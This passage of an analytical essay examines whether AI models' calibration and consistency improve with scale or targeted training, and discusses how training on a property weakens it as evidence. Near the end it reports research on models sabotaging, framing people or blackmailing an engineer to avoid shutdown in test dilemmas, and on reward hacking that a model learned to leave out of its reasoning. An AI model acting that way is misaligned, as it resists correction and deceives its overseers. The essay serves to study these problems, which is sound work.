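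Each explanation for inconsistency predicts a different pattern of errors. A model that lacks the knowledge should be wrong on nearly every wording of a question, perhaps with a different guess each time. Qwen3 1.7B's results on SimpleQA look like this.

A model that has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably should answer most wordings of a question correctly and fail on a few. GPT-4.1's results on the maths problems fit this pattern, as do most failures of the best models on *Humanity's First Exam*. Help with the method should also reduce such a model's errors. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts with a worked-out strategy improved cipher decoding most on the rarer shifts, possibly because the strategy explained how to wrap round from Z to A. The models could follow the procedure but had not reliably used it unprompted, much like the image generators that drew small blue circles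 only when researchers exaggerated the request.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions activate different patterns inside a model, only some of which lead to the stored answer. This is plausible, but they did not examine any model's internals.

A language model's tendency to produce likely text should bias its errors towards answers that are more common than the right one. The cipher results show this most clearly. Models also made this kind of error in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 8% of wrong answers addressed a more familiar version of the question. For example, some gave the standard solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. The percentage is approximate because a language model classified the errors.

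These explanations can all apply to the same error. The Bayes argument implies that how common an answer is in text matters most when the model has a weak grasp of the question, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it failed to retrieve it. Faghih and colleagues' labels for factual answers don't include whether a wrong answer was more common in text than the right one, so we can't use them to separate these influences.

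Repeated questioning can also fail to detect a model's tendency to produce likely text instead of the correct answer. If the model gives the familiar but wrong answer to a riddle on every try and in every wording, its answers are perfectly consistent. Finding such an error requires changing the riddle so that the right answer changes, then checking whether the model's answer changes too.

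## Comparisons across model sizes

In theory, as models get larger and their loss falls, they should improve on implied properties, acquire weakly constrained ones late, and show no reliable improvement on unconstrained ones. The ideal test would use models that differ only in size. Few such series exist, so most of the evidence comes from families of released models that also differ in other ways.

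Larger models usually get more answers right, and many measures of calibration and consistency improve automatically as accuracy rises. A larger model's better score is therefore evidence of better calibration or consistency only if the improvement is larger than the extra accuracy alone would produce.

### Calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers seldom publish full details of training. Among base models that answered directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

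This is somewhat unexpected for an implied property, since a larger model has a lower loss and so should be closer to perfect calibration. The reason is probably that miscalibration accounts for only part of the loss, and training removes most of that part early. Suppose a small model has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, while a large one has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy. If the loss counts only whether each answer is right, it averages 0.67 nats for the small model and 0.33 for the large one. Neither model could lower its loss by uniformly raising or lowering its confidence, and the large model's loss is lower because it is right more often.

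Size can still matter for very small models. Only the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was miscalibrated when it answered in full sentences. A model may need to reach a certain size before it can make the correction.

Earlier studies, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, found that larger base models were better calibrated, but these studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to a letter. A small model may be poor at matching letters to answers, which could make its calibration look worse than it would on open questions.

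An overconfident model's accuracy limits how large its calibration error can be. The error is largest when the model puts all its probability on one answer to every question, and it then equals 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. A model with 40% accuracy can therefore have a calibration error of up to 0.60, while one with 90% accuracy can have an error of at most 0.10.

An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed the share of its answers that are wrong, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models beyond what this ceiling requires. Suppose a small assistant is right 40% of the time with 85% confidence, and a large one is right 90% of the time with 97.5% confidence. The error falls from 0.45 to 0.075, but in both models it is three quarters of its maximum. People who use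 the large assistant will be misled less often, but only because it makes fewer mistakes.

Accuracy doesn't limit underconfidence in the same way. A model whose most common answer is always right, but makes up only 55% of its samples, has an error of 0.45. The researchers again found little correlation with accuracy, except that the error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. They were unsure whether that pattern is robust.

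### Consistency at equal accuracy

Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, each with and without long reasoning before the answer. Averaged over four datasets, answers depended less on how a question was worded when the model was larger or reasoned first. The researchers describe a positive correlation between consistency and scale, but accuracy also rose with scale.

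Their tables make it possible to separate the two. If a model has average accuracy a and its errors fall at random among the wordings, two wordings of a question will get different results (one right, one wrong) with probability 2a(1 − a). These are the figures for the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, without reasoning:

| Parameters | Average accuracy, all wordings | Two wordings get different results | The same, if errors fell at random |
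|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.3% | 23% | 49% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 16% | 35% |
| 4 billion | 85.6% | 12% | 25% |
| 8 billion | 87.0% | 11% | 23% |
| 14 billion | 89.0% | 9% | 20% |
| 32 billion | 88.9% | 9% | 20% |

At every size, each model's answers contradicted one another a little less than half as often as they would if its errors were random. Larger models were more consistent, but only by about as much as their accuracy predicts.

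Models of different sizes but similar accuracy were about equally sensitive to wording. Qwen 3 1.7B with reasoning, Qwen 3 4B without it and the older Qwen 2.5 7B all scored about 91% on the original wording of these problems. Two wordings of the same problem got different results 12%, 12% and 11% of the time, respectively.

Flawed paraphrases seem to account for a larger share of the inconsistency in the strongest models, so they may hide some of the improvement that comes with size. When the researchers added GPT-5 as a second judge of whether paraphrases kept the original meaning, the percentage of problems on which the 32-billion-parameter model's original result differed from its most common one fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. For the smallest model, it rose from 17.7% to 18.8%.

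The competition problems in MATH-500 provide some evidence of an extra gain in consistency. Qwen 3 1.7B and 8B both scored about 81% on the original wording, but 21% of the smaller model's paraphrase sets contained conflicting results, compared with 9% of the larger one's. Each model was tested on about 140 problems, so the gap is probably not due to chance. However, the 8B model was also more accurate on the paraphrases, and its score on the original wording was oddly low, nine points below the 4B model's. If a fault such as a limit on answer length made the 8B model fail certain problems however they were worded, that would also make it look consistent.

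On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, the smallest model appears the most consistent because it declined to answer 90% of them. From 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.2%, while the chance of getting different results on two wordings of the same question fell from 22% to 17%. The small rise in accuracy can hardly explain that fall. But the measure treats all wrong answers as the same result, so the larger model could have given a different wrong answer to each wording and still counted as consistent. The fall therefore mainly shows that the larger model was more consistent about whether to attempt a question.

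### Smaller and larger tiers

Kelly and colleagues sorted the main models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by product tier (efficient, balanced and flagship) rather than by measured size. The chance that a model was right on all sixteen tries at a family of easy questions generally rose with tier, but Google's balanced model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 85.8% and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. Each figure is uncertain by about six points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

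Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a lower-tier model, scored 67.6%. The questions were harmless, but Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from when they refuse, which has little to do with their ability to count mugs.

High accuracy and high reliability again go together. Kelly and colleagues calculated what each of the twelve best models would score if its failures on the four questions in a family were independent. The actual scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored 80.5%, compared with a predicted 77.4%.

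Their results also suggest that better models' errors are slightly less random, as well as fewer. This can be measured by dividing the chance of at least one failure in four tries at a question by the chance of failing a single try. The ratio would be 1 if errors depended only on the question, and nearly 4 for an accurate model if errors fell at random. For 17 of the 18 models, it is between 1.3 and 1.6, whether the model is right on 69% of single tries or 97%. Random errors would give the weakest model a ratio of only 2.5, so its errors are somewhat closer to random than those of the strong models. The remaining model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a ratio of 1.1 and nearly always fails the same few questions, but its error rate is equivalent to only about 12 of the 544 questions.

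The amount of reasoning can affect a model's score more than its tier does. At the lowest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's sixteen-try score fell from 67.6% to 35.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra's fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. Comparing a large model on a low setting with a small one on a high setting could therefore favor either one.

### Guessing

Even leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

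All four are among the most capable models available, so capability alone doesn't determine the rate. Their sizes are not public, however, and the firm ran them at different reasoning settings. Open models allow a better comparison. Calculating the same rate from Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results gives:

| Qwen 3 model | Guess rate without reasoning | Guess rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
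| 0.6 billion parameters | 10% | 62% |
| 1.7 billion | 37% | 79% |
| 4 billion | 51% | 73% |
| 8 billion | 49% | 41% |
| 14 billion | 74% | 38% |
| 32 billion | 71% | 52% |

Larger models generally guessed more without reasoning, but with reasoning the three largest guessed less than the three smallest. The two columns cover somewhat different questions, because the study kept only answers on which its automatic judges agreed. This difference is unlikely to explain a jump from 10% to 62% in the same model.

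Training choices can change how often a model guesses, even when its size stays the same. Llama 3 8B guessed on 40% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of parameters, guessed on 3%. But the share of right answers also fell, from 3.5% to 0.9%. The guessing rate was also 3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 49% for Qwen 3 8B.

Developers influence a model's guess rate when they decide how to reward a wrong answer compared with admitting it doesn't know, so a high rate is poor evidence that the model is too small or has learned too little. A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

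### Video models trained on simple physics

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment on scale in video. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, they trained generators of several sizes on simulated videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided, or followed a curved path under gravity. Because they had written the simulator, they could compare a ball's speed in a generated video with the correct speed.

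The training videos covered a limited range of speeds and ball sizes. Within that range, larger models and more training videos (from 30,000 up to 3 million) made the generated motion more accurate. Outside it, neither helped reliably, and the errors remained much larger. The models tended to imitate the most similar training examples. For instance, if training had included only fast balls, the models tended to make a slow ball speed up.

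This result fits the theory well. Predicting a wrong speed within the training range raises the loss, so a model with more capacity or data can reduce the error. The training loss doesn't measure errors outside that range, so it is the same whether the model has learned a general law of motion or a rule that works only at familiar speeds. Scale would help there only if larger models happened to favour the general law, and these models did not.

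More varied data did help in a related test, where models had to combine familiar objects in new ways. When the researchers increased the training scene types from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. Larger commercial generators train on far more varied footage, so fewer requested scenes should fall outside their training data. But the largest model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results how today's generators would behave.

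There is little newer evidence from released generators. In Gao and colleagues' test of motion speed, the smaller of two Wan 2.1 models was more accurate. This makes sense if the error comes from unlabelled playback speeds in the training videos, but it is only one comparison.

### A faster fall in pretraining loss

If weakly constrained properties appear as the loss falls, models should now be learning them sooner. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of 13 base models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

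Small reductions in loss can reflect a lot of learning. In Michaud and colleagues' fit to the Pythia models, reducing the loss by a tenth took about 3.6 times as many parameters. By their theory, the larger model would also have learned about 3.6 times as many separate pieces of knowledge. Some of the additional pieces could be regularities that were too rare, or affected the loss too little, for earlier models to learn.

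The trend may not continue at this rate. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this as the default explanation unless someone finds a better one, not as established fact. If gw is right, the newer models should still have learned more of the weakly constrained properties, but much of the acceleration was a one-time recovery.

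A lower loss on code also doesn't show that every weakly constrained property has improved. A developer could lower it partly by training on more code, which might do little for a model's knowledge of obscure birthdays. And these are language models, so the trend doesn't indicate when a video generator might produce a pulse.

### Why releases are a poor test of size

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what distinguishes one released model from another. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If o3 also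 turned out to be more consistent than GPT-4o, it would be a mistake to attribute that to a lower pretraining loss.

Developers often change several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more computation when models answer, more reinforcement learning, and written reasoning within the same few months. A comparison between models from before and after that period cannot separate the effects of these changes from one another or from the effect of any change in size.

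Even comparisons within the Qwen 3 series don't isolate the effect of model size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers gave the 32-billion-parameter model full post-training, but trained the five smaller ones largely to imitate the outputs of bigger models. Some of the smaller models' consistency may therefore come from the models they imitated, and the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models differ in training method as well as size.

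Commercial models also differ in ways that don't depend on size. A company can change how readily a model refuses, how long it reasons by default, or which instructions accompany every question. It can also sell a small new model as the successor to a large old one. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need to train several sizes on the same data with the same methods, repeat each training run with different random seeds, and test the base models before post-training.

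Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability around the time that reasoning models appeared. It found one in three of them, but the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, improved linearly throughout. In WeirdML V2, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI says one possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

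## What happens when a property is trained for

Comparisons across model sizes test whether an error fades as models get larger while the training objective stays the same. A developer who knows about the error can also change the objective. Developers can usually turn a measurement of a property into a reward, and once they train on that reward, the property is no longer unsupervised.

Training for a property makes it unclear what it would mean for an error to last. If errors stop counting once somebody trains against them, the pessimistic claim that errors last can never be shown false, because every corrected error is excluded. But if any fix counts against the claim, a developer can make it false by correcting a single error. A more useful test is whether fixing one property also improves related ones that were not trained for. If only the trained property improves, the cause of the original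 error may remain even though the error itself is gone.

### A reward for honest confidence

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. They used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

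where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that dates from 1950.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p·[1 − (q − 1)²] − (1 − p)·q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, giving the first with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Giving the second with 40% confidence earns 0.16, and giving the first with 100% confidence earns 0.20.

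The correctness term is essential because the Brier score alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. An honest 60% answer would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The same problem would arise if the logarithmic score used in pretraining replaced the Brier score in the combined reward, since an honest 50% answer would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. More weight on correctness would help with 50% answers, but the problem would remain for answers that are sufficiently unlikely to be right.

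### Calibration outside the training questions

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 maths problems. They tested each version on questions like those in its training and on several other datasets:

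| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
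| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated when they measured how often a model gave each answer. The base model's large errors were in the confidence it stated in words, so they do not contradict that finding.

After training on correctness alone, the HotpotQA model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly what it would have had if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it elsewhere. It lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point.

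The model trained with the Brier term also wrote more, because it analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. It used 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, while the correctness-only model used 92. Without the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

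On the other datasets, training with the Brier term made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the base model and 0.50 after training on correctness alone. A model could improve its calibration on unfamiliar questions just by stating lower confidence in everything, but that would not improve this separation. Still, the calibration error on those datasets was 0.21, seven times the error on HotpotQA, so much of the improvement did not carry over.

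Damani and colleagues also checked a related property that they had not trained for. When a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The reward scores each attempt separately, so it doesn't depend on this total. On HotpotQA, the totals were still close to 100%. On other datasets they were too high, though closer to 100% than those of the correctness-only model. Coherent totals therefore look like an implied property of the new objective. They follow from accurate confidence in each answer, but only on the kinds of question where the model has learned to state its confidence accurately.

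One attempt to improve the method had a larger drawback. Before the maths training, the researchers trained one version of the model to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. Its calibration error on other datasets fell to 0.18, the lowest of any version, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, below the base model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

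### Rewarding answers that agree

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained consistency directly, without asking for a stated confidence. Their models answered each training question eight times, and a judge decided which answers meant the same thing. Each answer then earned

reward = c + λ·[c·a + (1 − c)·(1 − a)]

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. The weight λ rose from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. A right answer earns more if the others agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't.

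Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three share one mistake and the last has a different mistake. With λ at 1, each right answer earns 1.43, each shared mistake 0.71 and the isolated mistake 1. Training therefore makes repeated mistakes less likely, so agreement becomes a better sign that an answer is right.

Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, this time without the paragraphs that contain the answers. They calculated each model's confidence from the agreement among 16 new answers. These are the calibration errors before and after training, with the last two columns averaged over three other question datasets:

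| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.305 | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.109 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.141 |

On HotpotQA, the error fell by about two thirds for every model. The improvement carried over less well to the other datasets, where the error fell by 55% for Qwen but only 23% for Mistral and 16% for Llama.

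Average accuracy over the four datasets was within two percentage points of the average from training on correctness alone. The largest shortfall was on HotpotQA, where Llama's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 27.0%, compared with 30.8% for correctness-only training. The reward formula may be one reason. Late in training, when λ is 1.2, an answer that matches none of the other seven receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 1.2 if it is wrong, so the formula discourages right answers that the model seldom finds.

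When Llama was rewarded for agreement but not for correctness, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model can earn nearly all of this reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

This training makes a model more consistent when it is right and less consistent when it is wrong, so a simple count of contradictions could rise or fall. The main results also concern repeated answers to the same wording, so they don't show whether the models became less sensitive to rewording, which was the problem Faghih and colleagues measured.

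Yu and colleagues also tried Damani and colleagues' reward on the same three models, with less success. Calibration error on HotpotQA was between 0.18 and 0.24, compared with 0.03 in the original study. Averaged over the four datasets, training lowered the calibration error, but it also lowered the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence moved closer to their average accuracy but did not become more informative about individual answers.

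Differences between the two studies could explain why their results disagree. Yu and colleagues used models that had already gone through post-training, half as many examples and no supporting paragraphs, and were testing a competitor to their own method. But the disagreement is still a reason not to assume that honest confidence, once trained, will carry over to other models and tasks.

### Calibration from a deliberately wrong target

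Developers can also reduce overconfidence without measuring it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target assigns 100% probability to the next token in the example. Label smoothing lowers this slightly and spreads the remainder over the whole vocabulary. Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing improved the calibration of instruction-tuned models on exam questions with a negligible effect on accuracy. The benefit was much smaller for Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion.

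Unlike the Brier score, label smoothing does not reward honesty. If a token comes next 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of about 81%. This pushes the model towards underconfidence on its fine-tuning data, which may partly cancel its overconfidence on exams. Huang and colleagues give a different explanation, that smoothing keeps the model's internal features more diverse. If the errors cancel, a good calibration score would come partly from a well-chosen β and would be weaker evidence that the model can judge when it is likely to be right.

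### Editing the pulse in a video

Researchers can also deliberately set or remove the pulse signal in a video of someone's face. Privacy is a good reason to do this, because a person who posts such a video may not want strangers to estimate their heart rate from it. *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* is one of the papers on changing such signals while keeping the video's appearance.

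Editing the video improves privacy but removes the true record of the person's pulse, so a doctor could not use the video to measure it remotely. There is also little reason to expect related properties to improve. Changing the heart rate in a video of someone resting does not make their breathing match it, and an editing method can produce a chosen rate without representing how a heart works.

### Training on cases like the test

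The clearest comparison of narrow and broad training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model works as an agent and can pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime, or blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

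Anthropic trained Claude 4 to behave harmlessly mostly in ordinary chats, where the model had no tools and took no actions. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training covered the dilemmas poorly, and that in them the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, probably including science fiction. They inferred what the model had learned from behaviour that its training covered poorly, and then tested the inference. Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, with no change to the later training, reduced its misbehaviour in the dilemmas, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

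Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in dilemmas similar to those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

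The researchers then trained on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The resulting model did as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also had the best overall score on an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

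Released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate on the test was near zero. In situations unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that the narrow training has limited benefit and also makes misalignment harder to detect, because a low score on the dilemmas no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere.

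### Whether a trained property is still evidence

One view is that training on a property destroys its value as evidence. On this basis, thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because the model may learn to evade the signal while still misbehaving.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that directly trained the model's written reasoning. According to the report, the model mentioned reward hacking (earning reward through unintended shortcuts) 61% less often, while the share of these shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

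Training for a property can make it much weaker evidence of what a model has learned. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that when developers don't train for a property, 90% of models that have learned the real process get it right, compared with 10% of other models. A right result then multiplies the odds that a model has learned the process by 9. If developers train for the property and the figures become 99% and 90%, a right result multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

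A wrong result would still be informative after the training, when it divides the odds by 10, compared with 9 before. If a model still gets a property wrong after direct training, something is probably preventing it from learning the property, though the obstacle could be compression or the model's design.

*Model Spec Midtraining* gives a more direct reason to distrust success on a trained behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could generalise to different values depending on which documents they had received. An observer who knew every fine-tuning example therefore could not tell from those examples alone which values a model had adopted.

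The other response is that even if developers correct every error they know about, observers can still measure properties that developers haven't trained for. Damani and colleagues could no longer find good calibration on HotpotQA surprising, but they could check whether a model's confidence in rival answers added up sensibly. Anthropic's dilemmas became a poor test of Sonnet 4.5, but the company's audits still revealed misbehaviour.

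Testing an untrained property instead seems right in principle, since no developer can train on everything, but a good replacement is hard to find. It needs a known right answer and a reason to expect that a model that had learned the real process would pass. It must also differ enough from the trained property that a narrow fix for one would not carry over to the other. Even then, the developer could train on the replacement too.

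A test also becomes weaker evidence when researchers use it to choose their training data. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data on the dilemmas, so the success of the advice chats on that test is partly a result of selection. Their audit result is better evidence that the improvement was general, provided they did not also use the audit to choose the data.
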